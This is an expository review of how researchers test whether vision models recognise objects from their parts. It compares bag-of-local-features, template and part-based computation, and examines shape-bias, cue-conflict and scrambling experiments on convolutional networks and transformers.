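# Testing Whether Vision Models Recognise Objects from Their Parts

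## What recognising an object from its parts would involve

Object recognition is the ability to tell what kind of thing an image shows. People can name a dog or a chair in a photograph almost at once, and parts seem to play some role in this. When people describe an unfamiliar object, they tend to list its parts and say how they join, and they still recognise a chair when one of its legs is missing. Vision models trained on labelled photographs now give the same answers as people on ordinary pictures, and some display a head or a wing as the reason for the answer. The label alone doesn't show whether a model works from parts, because quite different computations can produce the same label.

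### Three ways to label a dog

Take a photograph of a dog standing side-on. A program could go through the image in small regions, score each region for how strongly it suggests a dog, and add up the scores. This is a bag of local features. If $p_i$ is the $i$-th region and $e_{\text{dog}}(p_i)$ is the evidence for "dog" in it, the score is

$$S_{\text{dog}} = \sum_i e_{\text{dog}}(p_i)$$

The program uses the same formula to compute a total for every category, then picks the category with the largest total. The formula doesn't include positions, so an eye or a patch of fur counts for the same amount wherever it appears in the image.

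In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) trained a program of this kind, BagNet, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand categories. BagNet scores small squares of the image separately and averages the scores, which picks the same category as adding them. With squares 33 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide, its five best guesses included the right category 87.6% of the time. But Brendel and Bethge point out that, for a program like this, five loose wheels would be better evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle. Adding the scores also has a testable consequence. If a dog's nose and tail are both covered, and the covers are further apart than the width of one square, the score changes by exactly the sum of the changes from covering each one alone.

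A different program could compare the whole picture with what it has stored about dogs: a mass at one end, uprights below, and something thin at the back. This is whole-configuration matching. In its simplest form, the program lays a stored picture, called a template, over the image and measures the fit. Subtler forms tolerate shifts and changes of size. In all of them, the score depends on the overall arrangement, and no quantity inside the program represents "leg", so the program can't use anything it has learned about dogs' legs to recognise a horse.

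Part-based computation represents parts separately, reuses them across objects, and uses the relations between them. In its simplest form,

$$S_{\text{dog}} = \sum_k a_k(x_k) + \sum_{j<k} r_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

where $a_k(x_k)$ measures how well the image at place $x_k$ matches part $k$ (the head, say), and $r_{jk}$ measures how well the places of two parts suit the way a dog is built. The program looks for the placement that makes the total largest. Relation scores spoil the neat addition that holds for a bag. Suppose the relation between head and trunk counts in the dog's favour. Covering the head removes that relation score, and so does covering the trunk, but covering both removes it only once. The joint loss is then smaller than the two single losses added together.

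Engineers have built detectors close to this formula. *Active Deformable Part Models* (2014) writes out the best-known type:

$$\text{score}(x) = F_0\cdot\phi(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_{x_k}\big[F_k\cdot\phi(x_k) - d_k\cdot\phi_d(\delta_k)\big] + b$$

Here $\phi$ describes the edges in the image at a given place, and each $F$ is a filter that responds to a particular pattern of edges. $F_0$ covers the whole object, and the other filters cover one part each. A part may sit away from its usual place, but its displacement $\delta_k$ incurs a penalty, and $d_k$ sets how steeply that penalty rises; $b$ is a constant. Even this model is not a pure case of recognition from parts, because its whole-object filter is a template and the formula provides no way for a horse detector to reuse a dog detector's leg filter. Real systems can mix the three computations, and a test may show only which of them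 dominates.

### What counts as a part

A part is a region of an object that people treat as a unit, such as a leg or a handle, and its borders usually lie where the outline bends inward. A square patch of pixels is not a part in this sense, because it may contain half an ear and some grass.

The point about borders has a geometrical basis. Hoffman and Richards (1984), in *Parts of recognition*, proposed dividing a shape into parts where its surface is most deeply concave, a rule that requires no knowledge of the object. They reasoned that when two solid bodies push into each other, their surfaces almost always meet in an inward crease, as they do where a candle enters the icing on a cake, so a crease is a good sign of a boundary between parts. On smooth surfaces, the rule uses the places where the surface curves inward most sharply. On the dog, it places boundaries at the angle between foreleg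 and chest and at the notch beneath the ear. The rule specifies the boundaries of parts but not their shapes, since no short list of cylinders and cones would cover every object.

Some of the evidence for the rule comes from line drawings that can be seen in two ways. In one drawing of a staircase, two dots lie on a single step before the view flips and on two neighbouring steps afterwards. The rule predicts this, because the flip turns every inward crease into an outward one. The drawing tests how people divide a shape, but not whether they use the divisions to recognise it. Hoffman and Richards argue that they do, because parts would be useful for recognition. Objects are often partly hidden behind others, and a memory that accepts an incomplete list of parts can still find a match. Bodies also move, and a template of an open hand fits a fist badly, but the fist still has the same fingers.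 Singh, Seyranian and Hoffman note that the rule is incomplete, because it marks points on an outline without specifying how to connect them into cuts, and they add a preference for the shortest cut.

Biederman's *Recognition-by-Components* (1987) proposes how the visual system divides an object into parts and uses them to name it. The system extracts the edges in an image, splits the object at deep concavities, and matches each piece to one of 36 simple volumes called geons. It then compares the arrangement of geons with arrangements in memory. A geon is the volume that a flat cross-section sweeps out as it moves along an axis. The cross-section has straight or curved edges, one of three kinds of symmetry, and a size that stays constant, grows, or grows and then shrinks. The axis is straight or curved, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 geons. Biederman chose these distinctions because they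 can be detected from most viewpoints. For example, a straight edge looks straight from nearly everywhere, so the viewer can recognise it without measuring lengths or angles.

In the theory, the relations between volumes matter as much as the volumes themselves. A curved arc makes a cup when it is attached to the side of a cylinder and a pail when it is attached across the top. Two or three geons in the right arrangement should be enough for quick recognition, which would explain why people can recognise partly hidden objects and new designs of chair.

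The theory covers only the first, rapid naming of things with definite boundaries, and leaves materials such as water and sand to be recognised by texture and colour. Biederman also concedes that recognition might depend on image features in particular relations rather than on the volumes they suggest. Todd and Petrov (2022), in *The many facets of shape*, credit the theory with a good deal of experimental support, but say that it offers no procedure for extracting the needed features from natural photographs and does little to explain smooth forms such as a tooth or draped cloth.

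A looser notion is the semantic part, which is anything people call a part, such as a wing, a wheel or a muzzle. Annotators can mark these parts on photographs by hand, and *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) presents a collection of such annotations for training and testing vision models. Named parts often begin and end at creases, but a dog's back has a name and no crease at either end. A model could therefore respond to one kind of part and not the other.

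### Whether people recognise objects this way

Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether people recognise objects from their parts, so human vision can't serve as a known example of part-based computation against which to measure programs. In structural-description theories such as Biederman's, memory holds an object's parts and their relations. In the main rival theory, which is view-based, people store several flat, viewpoint-specific images of an object, as Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr (1994) argue in *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?* In one version, each stored view responds more strongly the more closely a new image resembles it, and the viewer recognises the object when the weighted sum of the responses passes a threshold, without having to find parts such as legs.

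The two accounts make different predictions about unfamiliar angles. If memory holds a description that does not depend on viewpoint, people should recognise an object equally well from a new angle as long as the same parts remain visible. Peissig and Tarr (2007), in *Visual Object Recognition*, review experiments that contradict this prediction. Tarr and Pinker taught people to name novel shapes at certain orientations, then showed the shapes at others. Response times and errors both grew with the distance from a learned orientation. Bülthoff and Edelman found that people did best on new views that fell between familiar ones, as would a system that interpolates between stored images.

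These results count against a strong claim that viewpoint never matters, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that people recognise objects from their parts. Many of the experiments used objects with similar parts in different arrangements. Distinguishing them is more like telling one breed of dog from another than telling a dog from a chair, and Biederman's theory mainly addresses the latter. Bülthoff and colleagues warn that equal performance from every angle proves little, since a single distinctive local feature or many stored views could produce it. Biederman (2001) continued to support structural descriptions, while the review *Image-Based Object Recognition in Man, Monkey and Machine* favoured a model that combines stored images with structural information.

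Later work supports some role for structure. Tiedemann, Schmidt and Fleming (2022), in *Superordinate Categorization Based on the Perceptual Organization of Parts*, drew pairs of abstract shapes with the same limbs, placed opposite one another in one shape and staggered in the other. In 91% of trials people chose the staggered shape as the plant and the other as the animal. The placement of parts clearly matters to such judgements, but moving a limb also changes the whole outline, so a system that matches whole configurations could respond to the change too.

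Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, had people name objects that had misleading surface textures and were shown with or without shading. At typical viewing angles shading made no difference (95% correct either way), but at unusual angles it raised accuracy from 85% to 94%. Five networks instead gained more from shading at typical angles. Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to recover an object's three-dimensional form. But a three-dimensional form need not consist of parts, so the safest reading is that people use some kind of structure, for which parts are a strong candidate.

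### The models under test

The models are deep neural networks, large collections of simple units with adjustable connections. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, stress that such a network learns from its training data alone which features of the input matter, so its programmers do not specify parts such as legs.

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which applies small filters at every position. Early filters respond to tiny neighbourhoods, and later ones combine those responses. The area of the input image that can affect a unit is called its receptive field, and it usually widens from layer to layer. Brendel and Bethge made BagNet by modifying ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, to keep receptive fields small. A unit whose receptive field is only 33 pixels across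 cannot detect how a dog's head relates to its tail if they are further apart than that. A larger receptive field does not guarantee that a unit uses this relation, since a unit whose receptive field covers the entire image may still use only the fur.

A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, often 16 pixels wide, and uses a mechanism called attention to let each square exchange information with any other. It can therefore relate distant regions from the start. The squares don't correspond to parts of objects, so if the network represents legs, it must have learned during training to assemble them from squares.

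A vision-language model takes both images and text as input. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) describes CLIP, an early and influential example, as learning which images and texts belong together. Other vision-language models generate sentences in answer to questions. These models can generate an explanation that attributes their identification of a dog to its muzzle and paws. Such explanations are a new kind of evidence, but they can also be misleading.

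### Behaviour, computation and explanation

The question of whether a model uses parts combines three separate questions. The first is whether the model's answers change when someone alters the image in the same way they would if it recognised objects from their parts. The second is whether the network represents parts separately, reuses them and combines them by their relations. The third is how faithful the explanations for the model's answers are, whether they are given as words or highlighted regions. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model's output depends on, and even a sensible explanation can lack it.

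Accuracy on ordinary photographs does not settle any of these. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) explain in *MindSet* that shape and texture go together in such photographs, so a network that relies on texture can predict the responses of a visual system that relies on shape. Their solution is to test networks on images that experimenters have altered to separate the two cues. Wichmann and Geirhos judge that heat maps and similar methods of looking inside networks do not yet adequately explain what the networks have learned, so these methods cannot yet replace such tests.

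BagNet shows that the answers to these questions can differ. One ImageNet category is the tench, a large fish that anglers like to hold up for the camera. BagNet often labels these photographs correctly, as a program that recognised fins and a tail would. But it works by adding up evidence from patches of the image, and Brendel and Bethge found that much of the evidence for "tench" came from human fingers against a greenish background. Its heat map is still faithful, because the evidence on the map combines to give exactly the score that decides the label. A caption that credited the fins would be wrong, even though it would sound far more reasonable.

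A network's behaviour can also differ from what its inner layers suggest, so finding a trace of parts inside a model doesn't guarantee that its output depends on that trace. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* reports that VGG-16, an older convolutional network, shows a humanlike sensitivity to natural part boundaries in its middle layers, but that this sensitivity reverses in later layers.

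### What each computation predicts

Altered images can distinguish the three computations because the alterations affect each one differently. Scrambling a dog's pieces impairs whole-configuration matching and part-based computation, but not a bag of local features. To tell the first two apart, one can put a poodle's head on a Labrador's body, with everything in its usual place. The mixture may not resemble any dog in memory, even though every part and every relation is normal. If a model's score holds up on the mixture but drops under scrambling, that suggests part-based computation.

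The predictions below are for pure cases, and "score" means the score for "dog". They assume that scrambling leaves the content of each piece intact and that whatever hides a part adds no evidence. A matcher with a very large store of dogs might have something close to the poodle–Labrador, and then its score would fall only slightly.

| Computation | Pieces rearranged | One part hidden | Parts of different dogs recombined in their usual places |
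|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of local features | Score stays the same | Score loses the evidence in the hidden region, whatever else is visible | Score stays high if the borrowed pieces carry strong evidence |
| Whole-configuration matching | Score drops sharply | Loss depends on how much the overall pattern changes; part borders have no special role | Score drops if the mixture is unlike every stored dog |
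| Part-based computation | Relation scores drop; part scores survive if the cuts follow part borders | Score loses that part and its relations; the visible parts still count | Score stays high, since parts and relations both fit a dog |

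## Images whose shape and texture belong to different objects

In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture belong to the same category, so experimenters separate them with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. If a network labels an image of a cat with elephant skin as "elephant", it has relied more on texture than on shape.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known test of this kind. At the time, a common account of convolutional networks was that their middle layers detect parts of familiar objects and their later layers combine the parts. A network that worked this way should classify an image by its shape when shape and texture disagree.

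### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle, cat and truck. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals, these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles have no typical surface, so they used pictures of many bottles crowded together. They replaced any picture that at least one of their four networks got wrong, because a network can't be expected to recognise a texture on a different object if it fails to recognise that texture by itself.

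To combine an object with a texture, they used style transfer, a technique that adjusts the pixels of a new image until a trained convolutional network responds to it in two required ways. Place by place, the responses should resemble those to the object photograph, which preserves the layout of the contours. Over the image as a whole, pairs of filters should respond together as strongly as they do to the texture picture. If $f_i(x)$ is the response of filter $i$ at place $x$, the quantity to match is

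$$G_{ij} = \sum_x f_i(x)\,f_j(x)$$

The sum runs over all positions, so $G$ does not encode where anything was. It may still encode features that people wouldn't call texture, such as the curve of a bottle's neck, if some filters respond to that curve.

The experimenters made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of object and texture, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of these the object and the texture came from the same category, so there was no conflict, and the analysis left them out. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The experimenters told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks chose among the same 16 categories. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

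$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Answers that match neither drop out of the calculation.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet (an early convolutional network), 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 gave one image of a cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and no kind of cat was among its top three predictions. Another group of people, told to ignore the shape and report the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias, so the human result doesn't depend on how people understood a vague instruction.

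The networks' preference for texture came largely from their training. Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that an object's texture no longer indicated its category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photographs. The low scores therefore apply to particular networks from the 2010s and the photographs they learned from, not to convolutional networks in general.

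### Local contours and whole outlines

"Shape" can mean the overall outline of a cat or the small curve at the tip of its ear, and a network could use the curve without using the outline. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tried to distinguish these two kinds of shape.

Baker and colleagues first filled 40 silhouettes with the surfaces of other objects, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, and showed them to VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16. Its first choice out of a thousand categories matched the shape for five images and the texture for four, so it usually recognised neither. When only the probabilities of the two labels were compared, the texture label had the higher one for 23 of the 40 images. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same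 group, describes this as classification by texture, which is a stronger claim than those counts support. The results differed more by kind of object, with the shape label more probable for 14 of 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggested that the claw of a hammer is distinctive even in close-up, while the contours of most four-legged animals look much alike until one sees how they fit together.

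They then made two altered versions of six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. In one, they rearranged the pieces, which kept most of the small curves but destroyed the outline. The right label stayed among the network's top five guesses for five of the six, whereas people who saw the images for one second recognised only 23%. In the other, they kept the outline but gave it a sawtooth edge. People recognised 92% of these, but the network's top five guesses never included the right label.

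The apparent reversal between people and the network rests on only six images, and both halves of it need qualification. Rearranging the pieces did hurt the network's performance, since its average probability for the right label was more than twice as high for the intact silhouettes. The sawtooth edge added new features as well as removing old ones. Many of the network's guesses for these images were poodles and other curly-coated dogs, so the teeth may have acted as strong evidence of fur and outweighed whatever the outline contributed.

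Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Local features and global shape information in object classification*, used simpler figures. They retrained AlexNet to distinguish plain outlines of circles and squares, then tested it on eight figures that were either squares made of little half-circles or circles made of little corners. The network classified six of the eight by these small elements rather than by their overall shape.

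Baker and colleagues next trained the network on circles and squares made of clouds, stars, squiggles or plain lines, so that the elements no longer indicated the correct label. Its labels then matched the overall shape in six of the eight test figures. But it gave the same labels, just as confidently, after they broke four of the figures into disconnected fragments, which suggests that it had not learned to use the whole outline. It also labelled a circle as a square when the circle was made of fewer, larger corners. They infer that the retraining had shifted the network towards larger pieces of contour, but that it still did not use the arrangement of those pieces.

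Baker and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 that Geirhos's group had trained on stylized images, to see whether a network with more shape training would do better. It labelled almost everything a circle, even a rectangle with extra corners. They count this as a lack of sensitivity to overall shape, but it is hard to tell what a network was using when it gives nearly the same answer every time. Its last round of training was also on ordinary photographs, whereas the 81% shape bias was measured in a network trained only on stylized images. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether a strongly shape-biased network uses whole outlines.

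### The trouble with a ratio

Shape bias also has a purely arithmetical weakness, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, illustrate with two imaginary models. One gives the shape category for 8% of the images and the texture category for 2%. The other gives them for 80% and 20%. Their shape biases are identical:

$$\frac{8}{8+2} = \frac{80}{80+20} = 0.8$$

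Yet the first model recognises neither cue in nine images out of ten. A model's shape bias can also rise because it has become worse at using texture, even if it is no better at using shape. Kim and colleagues found something like this when they gradually reduced the precision of the numbers stored in ResNet networks from 32 bits to 2. The networks became less accurate on ordinary photographs, and their shape bias on the cue-conflict images increased.

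The measured shape bias also depends on which answers the networks are allowed to give. Averaged over many convolutional networks, the first choice among all the ImageNet categories matched the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. When Kim and colleagues limited the same networks to the test's own categories, the figures for the same images rose to 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with the full set of answers and 40% with the shorter one.

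Geirhos and colleagues plotted the share of trials in which the answer matched either the shape or the texture, and they noted that many of the images were hard for both people and networks. When the shape bias is reported without that share, readers can't see how difficult the images were.

### Three objections to the original images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the images and to the way people answered. First, the textures contain pieces of shape. Parts of chairs are visible in a boat covered with "chair texture", so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to contours. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which favours the texture category in any network that gathers evidence from the whole image. Third, people answered by clicking on icons of object silhouettes,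 which may have nudged them towards shape.

Other experiments support the objection about the background. In a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, the networks' preference for texture weakened when the texture filled only the silhouette. Baker's 23 to 17 result came from images of the same type. Cutler and colleagues also used such images, with textures cut to the outlines of computer-generated objects on a black background, and found an average shape bias of 56% across five networks. These experiments used different networks and categories, so the background may not explain the whole difference, but the extreme scores came from images in which the texture also covered the background.

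The icons seem to matter less. In Cutler and colleagues' experiment, people were told in advance whether to report the shape or the texture, and they answered by pressing keys. When the images had no shading, they named the shape correctly in 87% of trials and the texture in only 56%. People evidently find shape easier to recognise in such images even when there are no silhouettes to click on.

### Removing one cue at a time

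Burgert and colleagues propose removing cues from ordinary photographs one at a time and measuring how much recognition declines, so that no image contains conflicting cues. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories, most of them chosen because a ResNet-50 had labelled them with high confidence. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly spares strong edges. They suppressed overall shape by cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and what they call local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph.

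The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on the original photographs. The version of CLIP in the table is a vision transformer.

| Observer | 9 large tiles shuffled | 36 small tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
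| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed, but almost three quarters when small tiles of the image were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture.

The comparison between columns is less reliable than it looks, because the treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing left about 52% of the texture in an image, while fine shuffling left about 18% of the shape. A network could depend equally on shape and texture and still do much worse on the shuffled images than on the smoothed ones.

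It is also doubtful that fine shuffling removes only local shape. It would damage even a pure bag of local features, including any that describe texture. BagNet, for example, ignores where its 33-pixel squares lie, so shuffling would not affect it if the squares stayed intact. But in an image 224 pixels wide, each small tile is about 37 pixels across, and a 33-pixel square fits entirely inside one in only about 2% of its possible positions. In the rest, it contains pieces of unrelated tiles. With the nine large tiles, about a third of the positions are still intact. The cuts also create new straight edges, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such block-like artefacts may themselves affect a network. The 28% shows that ResNet-50 needs undamaged regions larger than the tiles, but not whether it needs them for their contours, for their surface patterns, or because the new edges interfere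 with recognition.

Comparisons down a column are safer, since people and networks were tested on the same damage. With the small tiles shuffled, people kept 76% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 kept 28%, so people recover something from the fragments that this network doesn't. Better training closes much of the gap, but some of that improvement may arise because modern training often blanks out pieces of images, which may make a network better at handling damaged images in general.

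Removing a cue also measures something different from making two cues conflict. If fur and outline are each enough to identify a cat, removing either one barely lowers accuracy, and the result doesn't show which the network would follow if they disagreed. A network could keep 80% of its accuracy on smoothed photographs and still label a cat with elephant skin an elephant. The experiment does show that ResNet-50 can recognise objects with much less texture than many people expected from the original result, but it doesn't establish the title's claim that there is no bias towards texture.

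### Cleaner images and a different score

Kim and colleagues rebuilt the images and the score, and called the result REFINED-BIAS. They chose ten categories that people recognise chiefly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise chiefly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The set has 300 images per category, or 6,000 in total. They put shape and texture cues in separate images, so a network never has to choose between them.

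The new score uses the position of the right category in the network's full ranking of its answers. First place earns 1, second place 1/2, and hundredth place 1/100. Shape sensitivity is the average over the $N$ shape images,

$$\text{shape sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of the right category for image $i$. If a network ranks the right category first, second and fourth on three images, its sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. Texture sensitivity works in the same way. Kim and colleagues still calculate a preference, by dividing one sensitivity by the sum of the two, but they report the sensitivities as well. A network that has lost its grip on both cues can then no longer pass for one that has become better at shape.

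The new images are easier to recognise than the cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in images from both sets, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For shape, agreement was 0.98 on the new images and 0.73 on the cue-conflict images. For texture, it was 0.80 and 0.29. If people so often disagree about which texture a cue-conflict image contains, it is hard to interpret a network's failure to report the shape as a preference for that texture.

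ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on the new test, which is almost exactly even, and 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues found that larger models prefer shape on the new test, with a significant preference in every version they tested of OpenCLIP (an open counterpart of CLIP) and DINOv2 (which learned from images without labels). On the cue-conflict images, two of the three OpenCLIP models showed no clear preference.

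The figure of 0.49 also depends on the materials. Shape sensitivity comes from clocks and hourglasses and texture sensitivity from strawberries and coral, so a different choice of categories could shift the figure in either direction. Kim and colleagues validate the test partly by checking that training methods meant to encourage the use of shape do raise shape preference. The cue-conflict test shows a large rise after adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to tiny malicious changes in an image. Kim and colleagues count this against the cue-conflict test because nobody designed that training to promote shape. But a training method can have effects its designers didn't intend, so this is weak evidence about which test is right.

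### When the shape includes shading

Filled silhouettes are also limited because they show an object's border but not its surface relief. Cutler and colleagues avoided this by using 100 three-dimensional computer models in ten categories. They rendered each model from 12 directions and gave every view 100 different textures, producing 120,000 images. One set kept the shading and the shadows that one part of an object casts on another, and a matching set had only the filled outline.

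With shading, the five networks recognised the shape in 46% of images on average, up from 35%, and the texture in 19%, down from 27%. Their average shape bias rose from 56% to 70%. The networks' apparent preference for texture in filled silhouettes is therefore partly a response to missing information about shape. People improved less, from 87% to 92%, but they had less room to improve.

The networks may not have used shading to work out the solid form. As the previous section described, shading helped people mainly at unusual angles and the networks more at typical ones. Cutler and colleagues take this to mean that networks treat shading much as they treat texture, as a surface pattern that resembles patterns in the training photographs. If they are right, extra surface information raised the networks' *shape* bias, which is a problem for treating the score as a measure of how a network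 represents form.

Cutler and colleagues took a vision transformer that recognised the shape in 62% of the shaded images and retrained only its last layer, which weighs features that the earlier layers extract. Its accuracy rose to 98%, so the network must already have extracted features that distinguish these shapes but given them too little weight. However, the training and test images showed the same 100 object models from the same directions, so stored outlines of those objects could explain the improvement without any knowledge of trunks or handles.

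### Shape bias and parts

In the cue-conflict test, which used images combining one object's shape with another's texture, people answered almost entirely by shape, while standard networks of the time mostly answered by texture. Training ResNet-50 on different pictures reversed this result. The test is still strong evidence that those standard networks did not recognise objects as people do, but it gives no fixed measure of how much any network depends on texture, because the result changes with the background, the shading and the list of permitted answers.

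A high shape bias does little to show whether a model recognises objects from their parts. A model that labels the cat with elephant skin "cat" might be using parts, but it might also be matching the outline as a whole, or using a bag of local features such as an ear tip, a paw and the curve of a back.

Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture doesn't help identify the object. The version limited to squares 33 pixels wide included the right category in its top five guesses for 48.9% of the images, against 79.0% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. They emphasise the gap, which shows that relations over longer distances are useful for these images. But the BagNet still succeeded on almost half of them without being able to relate distant parts such as a head and a tail, presumably by using short stretches of contour. Even the shape cue in the cue-conflict images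 may be largely local. Kim and colleagues found that, across categories, networks' success with this cue correlated with their success on edge drawings but not on silhouettes. REFINED-BIAS doesn't separate local from overall shape either, because its definition of shape deliberately includes both the outline and distinctive local details.

A model with a low shape bias may still recognise objects from their parts. It could recognise a cat's leg mainly by its fur, so if the leg is covered in elephant skin, the model may well answer "elephant".

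## The same pieces in a different arrangement

A network with a high shape bias may still ignore how an object's pieces are arranged. To test this, experimenters rearrange the pieces without altering them. If the model's answer changes, the model has configural sensitivity, which a pure bag-of-local-features model lacks.

### How far local evidence goes

BagNet shows how well a model can classify images when it can't relate distant regions at all. Brendel and Bethge kept its receptive fields small by replacing most of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which cover a single position in the layer below. Even with receptive fields 17 pixels wide, less than a thirteenth of the image's width, BagNet's five top-ranked categories included the right one 80.5% of the time, which matches AlexNet.

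This shows that most ImageNet photographs can be recognised without using the arrangement, but ordinary networks might use it anyway. To test this, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm. It preserves the totals $G_{ij}$ that style transfer takes from a texture picture but, unlike style transfer, doesn't require filter responses to match at each position. The new image therefore has roughly the same local features in different positions. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on the scrambled images, although they report that people find many of them very hard to recognise.

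The comparison favours the network. The algorithm preserves statistics of a network's hidden layers, so it keeps the kind of information VGG-16 extracts but may not keep what human vision needs. It also fails to produce usable images for ResNet and DenseNet, two newer families of convolutional networks, so this result provides little evidence about them.

Brendel and Bethge also checked how far ordinary networks share BagNet's additivity, in which the loss from covering several distant squares together equals the sum of the losses from covering each one alone. They covered every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the image, and calculated the correlation between the joint loss and the sum of the single losses. VGG-16 showed few interactions between regions more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

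However, a correlation can miss a consistent discrepancy. If the loss from covering all the squares together were always half the sum of the losses from covering each one alone, the two figures would correlate perfectly without being equal. The test suggests that VGG-16 behaves much like a bag of local features, but it can't rule out interactions between distant regions. The resemblance was weaker in the better networks, which suggests that they were already using larger spatial relations.

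### Scrambling features instead of pixels

Burgert and colleagues shuffled the tiles of photographs, which damages every feature that crosses a cut. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) avoided this problem in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* by using a network to extract features from the intact image and then shuffling those features.

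Each model has two stages. The first is a convolutional network with a receptive field between 11 and 227 pixels wide, trained to classify images and then frozen. It outputs a grid of feature vectors, each describing the region around one position. The second stage takes this grid as input, combines neighbouring vectors over several layers until its units cover the whole image, and learns to classify the image. If the arrangement of small features is useful, the second stage should improve accuracy, and shuffling the grid should remove the improvement.

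Farahat and colleagues used about 75,000 black-and-white sketches, about 37,000 colour photographs of animals, and ImageNet. When the first stage had a small receptive field, adding the second stage improved accuracy greatly on the sketches but only modestly on the photographs. A second stage made entirely of 1 × 1 filters, which can't combine positions, hardly helped on any of the three collections, so the improvement came from combining positions rather than from having more layers.

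They then trained the second stage on a shuffled grid, using the same shuffle for every image. A fixed shuffle destroys no information, but it makes the filters combine vectors from unrelated regions. The improvement shrank for the sketches and disappeared for both collections of photographs.

Shuffling the grid only at test time gave similar results. Accuracy fell most on the sketches, less on ImageNet and least on the animals. When Farahat and colleagues swapped vectors only between neighbouring positions, accuracy fell much less, so most of the loss came from disrupting the larger layout.

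These experiments show that convolutional networks can learn spatial relations, although BagNet's success might suggest otherwise. How much they do so depends on their training images. A sketch has no fur or feathers, so a network has to use the lines and their arrangement, while many animals in photographs are recognisable from their surface alone. Even within ImageNet, scrambling affected some categories far more than others.

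Convolutional networks also seem to learn the arrangement of features only up to an intermediate scale, as Farahat and colleagues conclude. Such a network might depend on where a dog's eyes, nose and ears are within the head, but little on where the head is relative to the tail. Models whose first stage had a larger receptive field lost less from scrambling, because each of their features was already distinctive.

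### Silhouettes joined the wrong way round

In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) compared people and networks on black silhouettes of animals. They cut each silhouette across the middle, mirrored the bottom half from left to right, and rejoined the halves. A dog facing left ends up with its hind legs beneath its head. Almost every curve of the outline survives, but the two halves no longer fit together as one animal. They called the results Frankensteins. The raw data, published in *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape* (Baker, 2022), also include a fragmented version of the silhouettes.

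The flip made the animals harder for people to recognise, while the networks did about as well as before. In York University's *Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022), Elder argues that these networks lack the configural shape perception that people use, and that this could make the networks dangerous in real-world applications.

The result is evidence against the networks matching whole configurations, since a template of an ordinary dog should fit a Frankenstein badly. It does not show how much of each silhouette the networks used. A network that recognised a bear from the top half alone would be unaffected by changes to the bottom half. Such a network would not depend on the whole arrangement, but it might still use relations within the top half.

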